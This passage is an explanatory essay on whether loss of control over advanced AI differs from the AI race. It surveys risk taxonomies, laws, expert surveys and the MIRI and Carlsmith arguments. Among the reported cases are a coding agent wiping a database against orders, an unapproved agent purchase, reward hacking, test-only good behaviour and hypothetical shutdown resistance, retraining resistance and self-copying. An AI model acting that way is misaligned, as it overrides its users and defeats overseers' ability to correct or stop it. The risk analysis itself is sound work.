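# Is loss of control over advanced AI a separate danger from the AI race?

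## Two dangers and what it would mean for them to be distinct

Loss of control and the AI race are two dangers that researchers associate with highly capable artificial intelligence (AI). Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down AI systems whose actions matter. The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build the most capable systems first. It creates race dynamics, the pressure to move faster or take more risk because a rival might get ahead. Some researchers think people could lose control of highly capable AI no matter who builds it. Others think most of the danger comes from the competition and expect it to shrink if the competition stopped. A third group thinks both dangers are overstated.

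Small failures of control already happen. In one incident, a coding system wiped an entire production database even though its instructions forbade any changes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite it as a case in which people could not reliably direct an AI system.

Suppose, as a simple case of race pressure, that two companies each plan three months of safety testing. One hears that the other may release early and cuts its testing to three weeks, and the other then does the same. Neither has gained on the other, and both now sell a less tested product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem, in which every company spends less on safety than it would like while the order of the competitors barely changes. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised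 AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and a taste for risk alone did not explain their choices. Such a game cannot show how strong race pressure is inside a real company.

### Capability, alignment and control

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that far exceeds people in nearly all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest the gap between ASI and people might resemble the one between people and field mice. They think ASI may follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that do AI research would help produce better AI researchers, a loop called recursive self-improvement.

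Neither term has a precise threshold. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts, one of which requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise in training without anyone wanting it. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward a system for good results, but the reward only approximates what they want, and a capable system may find an unintended way to earn it. Rendall and colleagues point out that good behaviour in training is limited evidence of a system's goals, because many different goals could have produced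 it. The system might then act quite differently once it is in use. It could do harm without being hostile, for example by using up resources that people need.

Alignment and control are related but separate. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a system perfectly aligned with its developers stays controllable, and that strong enough safety measures might also keep a misaligned one under control. They add that researchers dispute whether any measures would be strong enough for a highly capable system. Stix and colleagues argue that a malfunction could cause people to lose control even after someone had solved the alignment problem.

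People can also lose control of AI without any AI system working against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts two kinds of scenario as loss of control, those in which AI systems actively undermine control measures and those in which people passively cede control. Uuk and colleagues describe the passive kind as people handing important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Some accounts of loss of control therefore include competition as a cause, which makes the two dangers harder to separate than the short definitions suggest.

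### Degrees of loss of control

"Loss of control" is too broad a label for both a wiped database and the end of human civilisation. Stix and colleagues tried to grade the range between them. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They classified these 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the result to define three degrees of loss of control.

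- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The database incident belongs here, and so does a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without asking, when its user had told it only to find the cheapest option. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure the team adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one of them an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and slows hospitals and ports to a crawl, until people take the systems offline and begin a slow recovery.
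- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would. The other four scenarios fall here.

Stix and colleagues do not regard Deviation as loss of control proper, since no concrete scenario in the literature was that mild. They used the same economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so their grading cannot distinguish a terrible but brief event from a lesser one that nobody can stop. They also left out human disempowerment as too uncertain to price. That is a large omission, because *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) surveys literature whose scenarios range from AI suddenly breaking out of a developer's laboratory to people becoming dependent on AI over years.

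### Commercial and military races

Companies race for customers and investment, and states race for power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, groups both under "competitive dynamics". The category covers any developer or state-like actor that rushes AI out for strategic or economic advantage and so becomes more likely to release an unsafe system. The prospect of a decisive advantage raises the stakes between states, because a lead that large would let its holder dominate all rivals, including militarily.

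Talk of such a race is common in the United States. In 2024, a congressional commission on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, doubt that China is yet racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own export controls on advanced chips. They worry that talk of a race could start one.

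### Distinct in concept, in cause and in remedy

People who call the two dangers "distinct" may mean that they differ in concept, in cause or in remedy. Brake failure and speeding are a rough parallel. They are distinct in concept, because either can happen without the other. They are less distinct in cause, because hard driving wears brakes out. Their remedies also differ, since brake failure calls for a mechanic and speeding calls for a speed limit.

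The two dangers are conceptually distinct if each can occur without the other, and it seems fairly clear that each can. A developer with no rivals could train a misaligned system, and two states could race with AI that does exactly what they tell it to do. Passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions to AI, is harder to separate from the race, but people may do this out of trust alone, even without competitors.

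Whether the two dangers have distinct causes is harder to judge, and it is a matter of degree. It depends on how much of the risk of losing control would remain if the race ended. Rendall and colleagues list several ways in which a race would raise that risk. It would leave less time to work on alignment, draw money and people away from safety research, make cooperation between the United States and China harder, encourage secrecy, and tempt developers to loosen restraints. These effects make it less likely that somebody solves the alignment problem in time, but they don't create the problem. How much risk would remain without a race therefore depends on how hard alignment is for a developer who has time.

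Two dangers are distinct in remedy when each needs its own measures. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that misalignment and competitive deployment "need not share the same causes or require the same safeguards". A developer can test a system, monitor it and restrict its permissions, but none of that gives a rival a reason to slow down. An agreement between states needs verification and does not by itself make anyone's AI obedient. Some measures help with both dangers. Joint safety research, which Rendall and colleagues think might succeed even if arms-control proposals fail, would make the first state to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to align it.

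### A race between people who control their AI

Crossing the two questions gives four situations.

| | People can reliably control the AI | People cannot reliably control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No race | Neither danger arises; misuse remains, and so does the power of whoever owns the AI | A lone developer can still lose control, but has more time to test and to stop |
| Race | The AI obeys, and rivals may still go to war or one of them may come to dominate the rest | Hurried developers are likelier to lose control, and war remains possible |

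Discussion of runaway AI tends to overlook the lower left cell. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race could lead to war. Faster development of military AI would automate more of warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. States that feared they were losing ground might even automate nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also hard to count, unlike aircraft or missiles, so each side could believe it would win. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might attack first, as states have done before when they feared a shift in power.

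Preventive war is the clearest case of a harm that comes from the race alone, because it rests on the belief that the rival *will* control what it builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the leading AI systems. Automating weapons is a more mixed case. Part of the worry is that AI short of superintelligence would miss things a human officer would grasp, or that an adversary would manipulate it, and both are small-scale failures of control.

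Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a preventive attack is likely. Policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. But they also point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war, and to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a flashpoint. These arguments rest on history and strategy, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of an attack, but they are enough to show that solving the control problem would not make a race safe.

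The same cell shows that whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that one group may have it while another has lost it. The citizens of a country that lost the race might have little say over their future even if every AI system in the world obeyed its owner.

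### How much of the risk belongs to the race

For distinctness in cause a simple measure is available. Let p1 be the chance of losing control with a race, and p0 the chance without one. The share of the risk that would disappear with the race, its attributable fraction, is

(p1 − p0) / p1

In an invented example, if the chance of losing control is 10% with a race and 2% without, the fraction of the risk attributable to the race is (10 − 2) / 10, or 80%. Of a hundred imagined worlds with a race, people lose control of AI in ten, and in eight of those ten they would have kept it without the race. Climate scientists use the same formula to ask how far warming is responsible for heat waves and storms. In the National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change* (2016), an 80% result likewise means that four in five such events would not have happened without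 warming.

The fraction doesn't measure how large the remaining risk is. Chances of 1% with the race and 0.2% without it also give 80%, and so do 50% and 10%. In the last case the race accounts for most of the danger, but a 10% chance of losing control would remain if the race ended. Judging whether the danger stands on its own therefore requires p0 as well.

The shares of a risk attributed to different causes also don't have to add up to 100%. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, the shares of oesophageal cancer deaths due to smoking, alcohol, high body mass, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco add up to 115.8%. If removing either smoking or drinking would have prevented a death, that death counts under both. The same holds for AI. If the race went on but engineers learned to control any system reliably, the invented 10% risk would fall to almost nothing.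 Nearly 100% of the risk is therefore attributable to the difficulty of control, while 80% of the same risk is attributable to the race. So even if most of the risk comes from racing, the technical problem is not necessarily minor.

The measure has a more serious limit. Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that the measure shows how much harm people could prevent only if someone can name an intervention that removes the cause and changes nothing else. In her example, a country that reduced obesity through diet and exercise would not save the same number of lives as one that did so through liposuction. An AI race could likewise end through a treaty with inspections, a voluntary slowdown or the victory of one side, and p0 might differ a good deal depending on which happened. For AI, both probabilities are also matters of judgement, because there is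 no record of past cases from which to estimate them.

### Risk if built and overall risk

An estimate of the chance of losing control can assume that somebody builds superintelligence, or it can include the possibility that nobody does. The difference matters because a race may determine whether and when superintelligence is built. Leonard Dung's argument, which Uuk and colleagues summarise, separates the role of competition in getting AI built from the technical difficulty of aligning it. Dung holds that it is feasible to build AI able to disempower humanity by 2100, that collective action problems will lead people to build it, that it will be misaligned because alignment is technically very hard, and that misaligned AI will try to take power because power helps with almost any goal.

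The overall risk from superintelligence is the chance that someone builds it by a given date, multiplied by the chance of losing control of it if someone does. Two hypothetical cases show how much these two chances can differ.

| | Chance of building it | Chance of losing control if built | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, race | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Case A, no race | 45% | 2% | 0.9% |
| Case B, race | 90% | 50% | 45% |
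| Case B, no race | 45% | 50% | 22.5% |

In case A, the race's share is 80% assuming superintelligence gets built, and 90% overall. Case B represents someone who thinks superintelligence is equally dangerous in anyone's hands. Here the race's share is zero assuming superintelligence gets built, but 50% overall, because superintelligence is half as likely to exist without a race. Two people could agree on every number in case B and still disagree about whether the race is to blame, depending on which share they use.

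The date also matters, because ending the race might only postpone superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will in the long run let developers reach it on widely accessible hardware. The chance of building it by 2100 would then be much the same with or without a race, and the benefit of the delay would depend on what people learned about control in the meantime. The calculation also leaves out anything that goes wrong before superintelligence. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose some degree of control to AI far below that level, and a race may affect that part of the risk differently.

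## How risk lists, laws and expert ratings classify the two

Some researchers list the AI race as a risk of its own, beside misuse and loss of control. Others treat it as a condition that makes every other risk on the list worse. The choice matters because people often cite such lists as evidence that the race and loss of control are separate dangers, or that one is part of the other.

### The race as a source of catastrophe

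In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published an overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. They divide the sources of catastrophe into four categories: malicious use (people deliberately doing harm with AI), an AI race, organisational risks (accidents at the organisations that build AI) and rogue AIs (systems that humans lose control of).

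"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" divides the AI race into a military contest and a commercial one. In the military contest, states hand more of warfare to machines because machines react faster than officers do. A system that retaliates automatically could then turn a minor accident into a major war, much as automated trading fed the sudden stock market crash of 2010. In the commercial contest, companies release products early and replace workers with AI, until people depend on systems they no longer run. As an example of haste, the paper cites Microsoft's launch of an AI-powered search engine in 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today", and within days the company's chatbot was threatening users.

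The rogue AI category covers failures that begin inside the system. One is proxy gaming, in which an AI system maximises a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle around collecting points and never finished the course. This is reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Goals may also drift, so that a system that learned to gather resources for a task goes on gathering them for their own sake. A capable system might even behave well only during safety tests, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions only when they were being tested. All of these failures could happen even if only one laboratory were developing AI.

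The two entries are connected, however. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that developers who put speed before safety are more likely to produce a rogue system, and that competition will make companies and states hand over control to AI voluntarily. As AI systems multiply, competition may also favour the ones that get round restrictions, because a system that only has to avoid getting caught has more options than one that has to obey the law. In turn, automated weapons that behave unexpectedly could escalate a conflict between states that were already racing.

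The Center for AI Safety also describes loss of control outside its entry on rogue AIs. Its entry on malicious use covers ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent that a developer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and told to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT researched nuclear weapons and wrote tweets, but had no means of doing more. The entry on organisational risks describes how OpenAI researchers accidentally modified a language model so that it produced the worst output it could. The four entries are therefore ways a catastrophe can start, and several of them can lead to the same outcome.

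In its passage on organisational risks, the overview argues that catastrophes happen even when competitive pressure is low. This is its most direct claim that danger would outlast a race. Its examples are the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the release of anthrax at Sverdlovsk. The anthrax case fits poorly, because the anthrax came from a Soviet military laboratory during the Cold War arms race. The two reactor accidents are better evidence that complicated technology can fail without pressure from a rival, but a reactor does not pursue goals or hide its faults from inspectors, as an advanced AI might.

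The list separates the two dangers most clearly by giving each its own set of remedies, and a government could adopt either set without the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI to counter the race. To counter rogue AIs, they recommend keeping AI out of critical infrastructure and open-ended tasks unless developers can prove it safe, and call for research on making models honest, transparent and robust.

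### The race as an amplifier

*The AI Risk Spectrum*, by Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible for the harm. Its three categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm. In systemic risks, harm emerges from the way AI fits into an economy or a political system, as when power becomes concentrated among a few people or people forget how to do things for themselves.

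Grey and Segerie classify the race as a "risk amplifier" rather than as one of the three categories of risk. An amplifier makes all three more likely and more severe. Their other amplifiers are accidents, corporate indifference, coordination failures and the unpredictability of new capabilities.

On the view that the race amplifies other dangers, it is dangerous only because AI is already dangerous in some other way. In the previous section's invented example, the race multiplies a 2% chance of losing control by five. If control were reliable, that chance would be close to zero, and multiplying it by five would add little risk.

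Classifying a danger as an amplifier rather than a source does not mean it matters less. In the same example, someone using the Center for AI Safety's list could put eight of every ten catastrophes under "AI race" and two under "rogue AIs", or put all ten under "rogue AIs" and note that haste caused most of them. Both classifications fit the same facts, so the choice between them is not evidence of how large either danger is.

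Some harms of a race fit the amplifier view quite well even when AI obeys its owners. A war with autonomous weapons belongs under misuse, and domination by the winner under systemic risks. Preventive war, which the previous section traced to the race alone, is harder to place because it requires neither a malfunction nor misuse of AI. Grey and Segerie warn that many risks are hard to classify cleanly, and say they chose their categories partly to make the subject easier to explain.

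### Loss of control in the law

Lawmakers have a narrower task than researchers because a legal duty has to apply to someone. Stix and colleagues point to three texts from 2025 that deal with loss of control: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill.

The EU's Code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment, deception and self-replication among the possible causes. Companies that follow the Code must assess their most capable models for this risk and three others: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the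 EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. The law does not define "loss of control". Its separate definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

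Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which has not become law. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control and other AI incidents are. Its definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, is the broadest of the three. It covers a system that acts against its instructions, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals its designers did not intend, resists shutdown, or "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity".

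These texts would classify the wiped database from the previous section differently. It would count as loss of control under the Senate bill because the coding system acted against its instructions, but not under SB 53's reporting rule, because nobody was hurt. Under the EU's Code, the answer depends on whether one bad episode is enough to show that people cannot *reliably* direct a model. The definitions also differ on permanence. Stix and colleagues note that the Code allows for people regaining control, while the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed expert review, counts only cases with no clear way of doing so. Stix and colleagues fear that without an agreed definition, officials will raise the alarm over trivial cases and overlook early signs of serious ones.

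None of the three definitions mentions competition. A race is also missing from the four risks in the EU's Code and from SB 53's list of catastrophic risks. This has an ordinary legal explanation. A company can test whether its own model resists shutdown, and a regulator can penalise it for failing to do so. But a race involves several companies or states, and no single company can measure, report or end it. The omission is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers consider the race harmless.

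These laws may still reduce race pressure, even though they don't mention it. If every developer must run the same tests, a company that runs them loses less ground to its rivals. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) make this argument in *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They expect regulation, liability, mandatory insurance and transparency rules to make safety less of a competitive disadvantage. They add that such rules mostly apply only within the country that adopts them. A country that restricts dangerous AI may still be harmed by AI built elsewhere, so they think addressing competition may require international coordination.

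### How 272 experts rated the two

The same MIT researchers, with colleagues at the University of Queensland, made the largest attempt so far to have experts rate both dangers on one scale. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. They published the results in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

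The panel had 272 members from 37 countries. The team recruited them by emailing people from its own database of conference attendees, published researchers and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, opening a public form for volunteers, and approaching others through professional networks. It could track responses only for the direct invitations and nominations, and 163 of those 826 people completed the survey. Members needed either two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Among those who gave their region, 79% came from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a company building the most advanced AI.

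In the first round, in September 2025, experts gave ratings and could add written reasons. In October they saw how the whole panel had answered, read the reasons, and could change their ratings. They did the same in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For each of 24 risks, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An expert might put 50 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 20 on "catastrophic". Catastrophic harm meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce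 them.

Experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so the groups that rated competition and misalignment only partly overlapped. The study's names for these categories are "competitive dynamics" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values".

| | Competitive dynamics | AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Experts claiming relevant knowledge | 68 | 125 |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | Outside the top five, so no higher than 3.44 |
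| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | 16.6% | About 17% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations | 7% | 9% |

The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe under business as usual are practically the same for competitive dynamics and misalignment. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics alone runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, too wide to rank one risk above the other. On average severity, competitive dynamics tied for first with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Yet when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, neither competition nor misalignment made the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts.

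Under pragmatic mitigations, the experts expected the danger from competition to fall by about 10 percentage points, compared with 8 for misalignment. That is surprising for such modest measures, because races are notoriously hard to stop. One expert thought developers could easily reduce competition within the industry by setting up a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another and share safety research. The same expert was less confident about rivalry between states.

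The Delphi team suggests three reasons why some risks fell further than others. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, mitigations may already be under way, or a risk that starts higher may have further to fall. The last reason cannot explain the gap here, since both risks started at about 17%. But the two-point gap is small and comes from different groups of experts. The team also deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have pictured better safety testing while another pictured an agreement to slow down.

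There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the numbers. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths. The Delphi's threshold is low enough to include events far less severe than extinction. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the lost pay alone would count as catastrophic, even if society were flourishing.

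The study also has no single category for loss of control. Handing key decisions to AI falls under "loss of human agency and autonomy". Systems able to deceive people or copy themselves fall under "dangerous capabilities", to which experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, the highest figure among the five most severe risks. Unforeseen behaviour among many interacting AI systems has its own category. The table above therefore compares the race only with loss of control caused by a system's own goals.

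Besides severity, the experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with it. For most risks they held developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) most responsible. They rated users and the general public the most vulnerable. The Delphi team links these findings to the race because competition penalises a cautious developer and also tempts it to lobby for weaker rules, so the two groups with the most responsibility could fail together. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the study's co-author Peter Slattery argues that laws and treaties may become necessary because companies and governments have little incentive to slow down.

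### Whether the experts counted the same harm twice

The origin of the categories is a reason not to read the two rows of similar percentages as evidence of two separate causes of catastrophe. The categories come from the *AI Risk Repository* (2024), a database in which Slattery and colleagues at MIT combined the risks from dozens of earlier lists. Those lists were too different to merge neatly. For example, a broad entry such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" did not correspond to a narrow one such as "Noisy Training Data". The team therefore built two classifications, one by subject and one by cause. The classification by cause covers whether a person or an AI system brings about the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arises before or after release.

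The Delphi study used the classification by subject. It lists competitive dynamics under socioeconomic and environmental harm (along with governance failure) and AI pursuing its own goals under system safety. Competitive dynamics could still cause AI to pursue its own goals, even though the two are in separate categories.

The study's definition of competitive dynamics, in which haste makes unsafe releases more likely, describes a cause of other harms. Those harms come from faulty systems, which have their own categories.

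Many experts followed this chain in their written reasons in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. One changed their scores for competitive dynamics after reading other people's comments, concluding that severe harms could be traced to cutting corners on safety and perhaps to reckless recursive self-improvement. In the same category, another gave a rogue AI taking down critical infrastructure as an example of what a race might produce. Experts commenting on misalignment also linked it to the race. One wrote that governments and regulators were the only actors able to defuse race dynamics efficiently, and so were among those most responsible for preventing misalignment. Another expected much of the benefit of mitigation to come from slowing AI progress. Under governance failure, one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 40%, reasoning that poor governance causes racing,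 which leads to dangerous AI.

Suppose a company rushes to release an AI system with a harmful goal, no regulator has required a test that would have revealed that goal, and the system hacks into a country's power grid and shuts it down. This one disaster belongs under competitive dynamics, governance failure, AI pursuing its own goals and dangerous capabilities. Four experts, each rating one of these categories, could all correctly count it.

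Double counting of this kind is reasonable, just as one cancer death can be attributed to both smoking and drinking, but adding the percentages together is a mistake. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the figures into a single total because the categories overlap. If the panel's averages were one person's consistent beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe from competition or misalignment would be between about 17%, if every catastrophe from competition also counted as one from misalignment, and about 34%, if no catastrophe belonged to both categories. The ratings do not show where in that range the chance falls.

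The Delphi team was aware of the problem but did not fully remove it. It chose this classification partly because the categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, and it wanted experts to rate clearly distinct risks. It also concedes that some categories overlap in practice, and that Slattery and colleagues dealt with this by filing each recorded risk under the single most relevant category. That rule keeps the database from listing a risk twice, but two experts rating different categories could still have the same catastrophe in mind.

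Researchers could measure the overlap between the two dangers by asking the same experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI with and without the race. They could also ask for the chance of a catastrophe from the race if developers could reliably control whatever they built. The pragmatic mitigations scenario cannot replace either question, because an expert could imagine it combining a slower race, better control and stricter laws.

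## Arguments that control could be lost without a race

The Delphi experts rated catastrophes from misaligned AI, but nobody asked them how likely those catastrophes would be without a race. Two well-known arguments are relevant here because they start from what highly capable AI would be like and bring in competition only later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, unless AI methods change a great deal first. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divides the argument for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI into six premises. He estimated the chance of one by 2070 at about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

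### From capability to extinction

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to a general audience in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, from the same year, makes the case independently of the book. Rob Bensinger was the essay's main writer, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. The argument has four steps.

The first step in the argument is that AI will not stop improving when it reaches the human level. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match of the board game Go against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after training for three days without any human games. Computers also have physical advantages over brains. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips,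 whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Recursive self-improvement could speed up AI progress further.

The second step is that superintelligence will pursue goals. MIRI means only that a system keeps steering the world towards some long-term outcome, whether or not it has anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish does this on a small scale, changing its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but always playing to win. A long project in an unpredictable world requires the same persistence, so companies that want AI to carry out such projects will end up with AI that pursues goals. A company would want such AI even if it had no competitors.

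The third step is that training does not determine which goals a system ends up with. Engineers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well rather than writing goals into it, and different goals could produce the same behaviour. Similarly, evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, but people acquired rougher aims, such as a taste for sugar and fat, which led to good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very powerful system to pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers inner alignment the more basic problem because developers cannot yet do it reliably.

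The last step in the argument is that the wrong goals would be lethal at this level of ability. A superintelligence that was indifferent to people could use up the air, water and energy they need. It might also remove them to stop them from building a second superintelligence with different goals. To suggest why people would lose such a conflict, MIRI imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI acknowledges that experiments would slow the scientists down, but says they would still soon have far better technology than everyone else.

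Some economists reason that even a much stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one, which suggests a better outcome for humans. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses once they had cars.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This figure is an overall judgement, without a probability for each step, and it includes their expectation that somebody will build superintelligence.

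### Why almost any goal favours gaining power

The last step depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who set out the idea in 2012, listed five of these goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

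An AI system whose only goal is to make a country's trains run on time could use more computing power to plan and more money to pay for repairs. It would also have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could not keep the trains on time afterward. If engineers decided to retrain it to save electricity instead, the trains would run later, so the system would better achieve its present goal if the retraining never happened. It would not need to fear death or love power for any of this to hold. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown or retraining would also help if its goal were to cure a disease or prove theorems.

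A small calculation shows why the claim covers most goals. Suppose a system can reach only one outcome if people shut it down, but any of nine others if it keeps running, and its goal ranks all ten in random order. Each outcome is equally likely to be ranked first, so the system has to keep running to reach its top-ranked outcome under 90% of the possible rankings. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choices. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (Hadshar, 2023) describes this proof and two later ones, which extend the result to systems that choose imperfectly and to systems that learn a goal in training.

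The calculation's obvious weakness is that developers do not pick goals at random. They train systems to be useful, and they would presumably penalise any power-seeking they noticed. If training reliably produced one of the rare goals that shutdown does not threaten, it would not matter that shutdown threatens most others.

Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as a prediction about real systems, and one that could turn out to be false. He gives an example of a harmful system that does not seek power. An AI system runs an electricity grid for two towns, and in certain storms a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them. It might do this without considering plans to gain more computing power or to stop engineers from correcting it. But Carlsmith suspects that such systems would be hard to produce on purpose, because they would understand that power would serve their objectives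 and would have to consistently disregard this.

Carlsmith answers the objection that most people do not spend their lives pursuing power by arguing that power is hard for most people to get. Few set out to found a billion-dollar company, but nearly everyone would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also live among others of roughly equal ability, under laws and moral limits that they mostly accept. A system far more capable than anyone around it would find power much easier to get, and might not share those moral limits.

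Experiments with simple games provide some support for instrumental convergence. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the other team, yet both sides learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no use for so that the seekers couldn't use them. However, the experimenters had not tried to discourage this behaviour, whereas a developer worried about safety would. Carlsmith himself lists instrumental convergence among the parts of his reasoning most likely to mislead.

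If a misaligned superintelligence had reasons to gain power and resist shutdown, switching it off would be difficult. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. A rival developer would give it one more thing to guard against, but its reasons to gain power and resist shutdown would apply even if the world had only one AI developer.

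### What a race changes if nobody can build superintelligence safely

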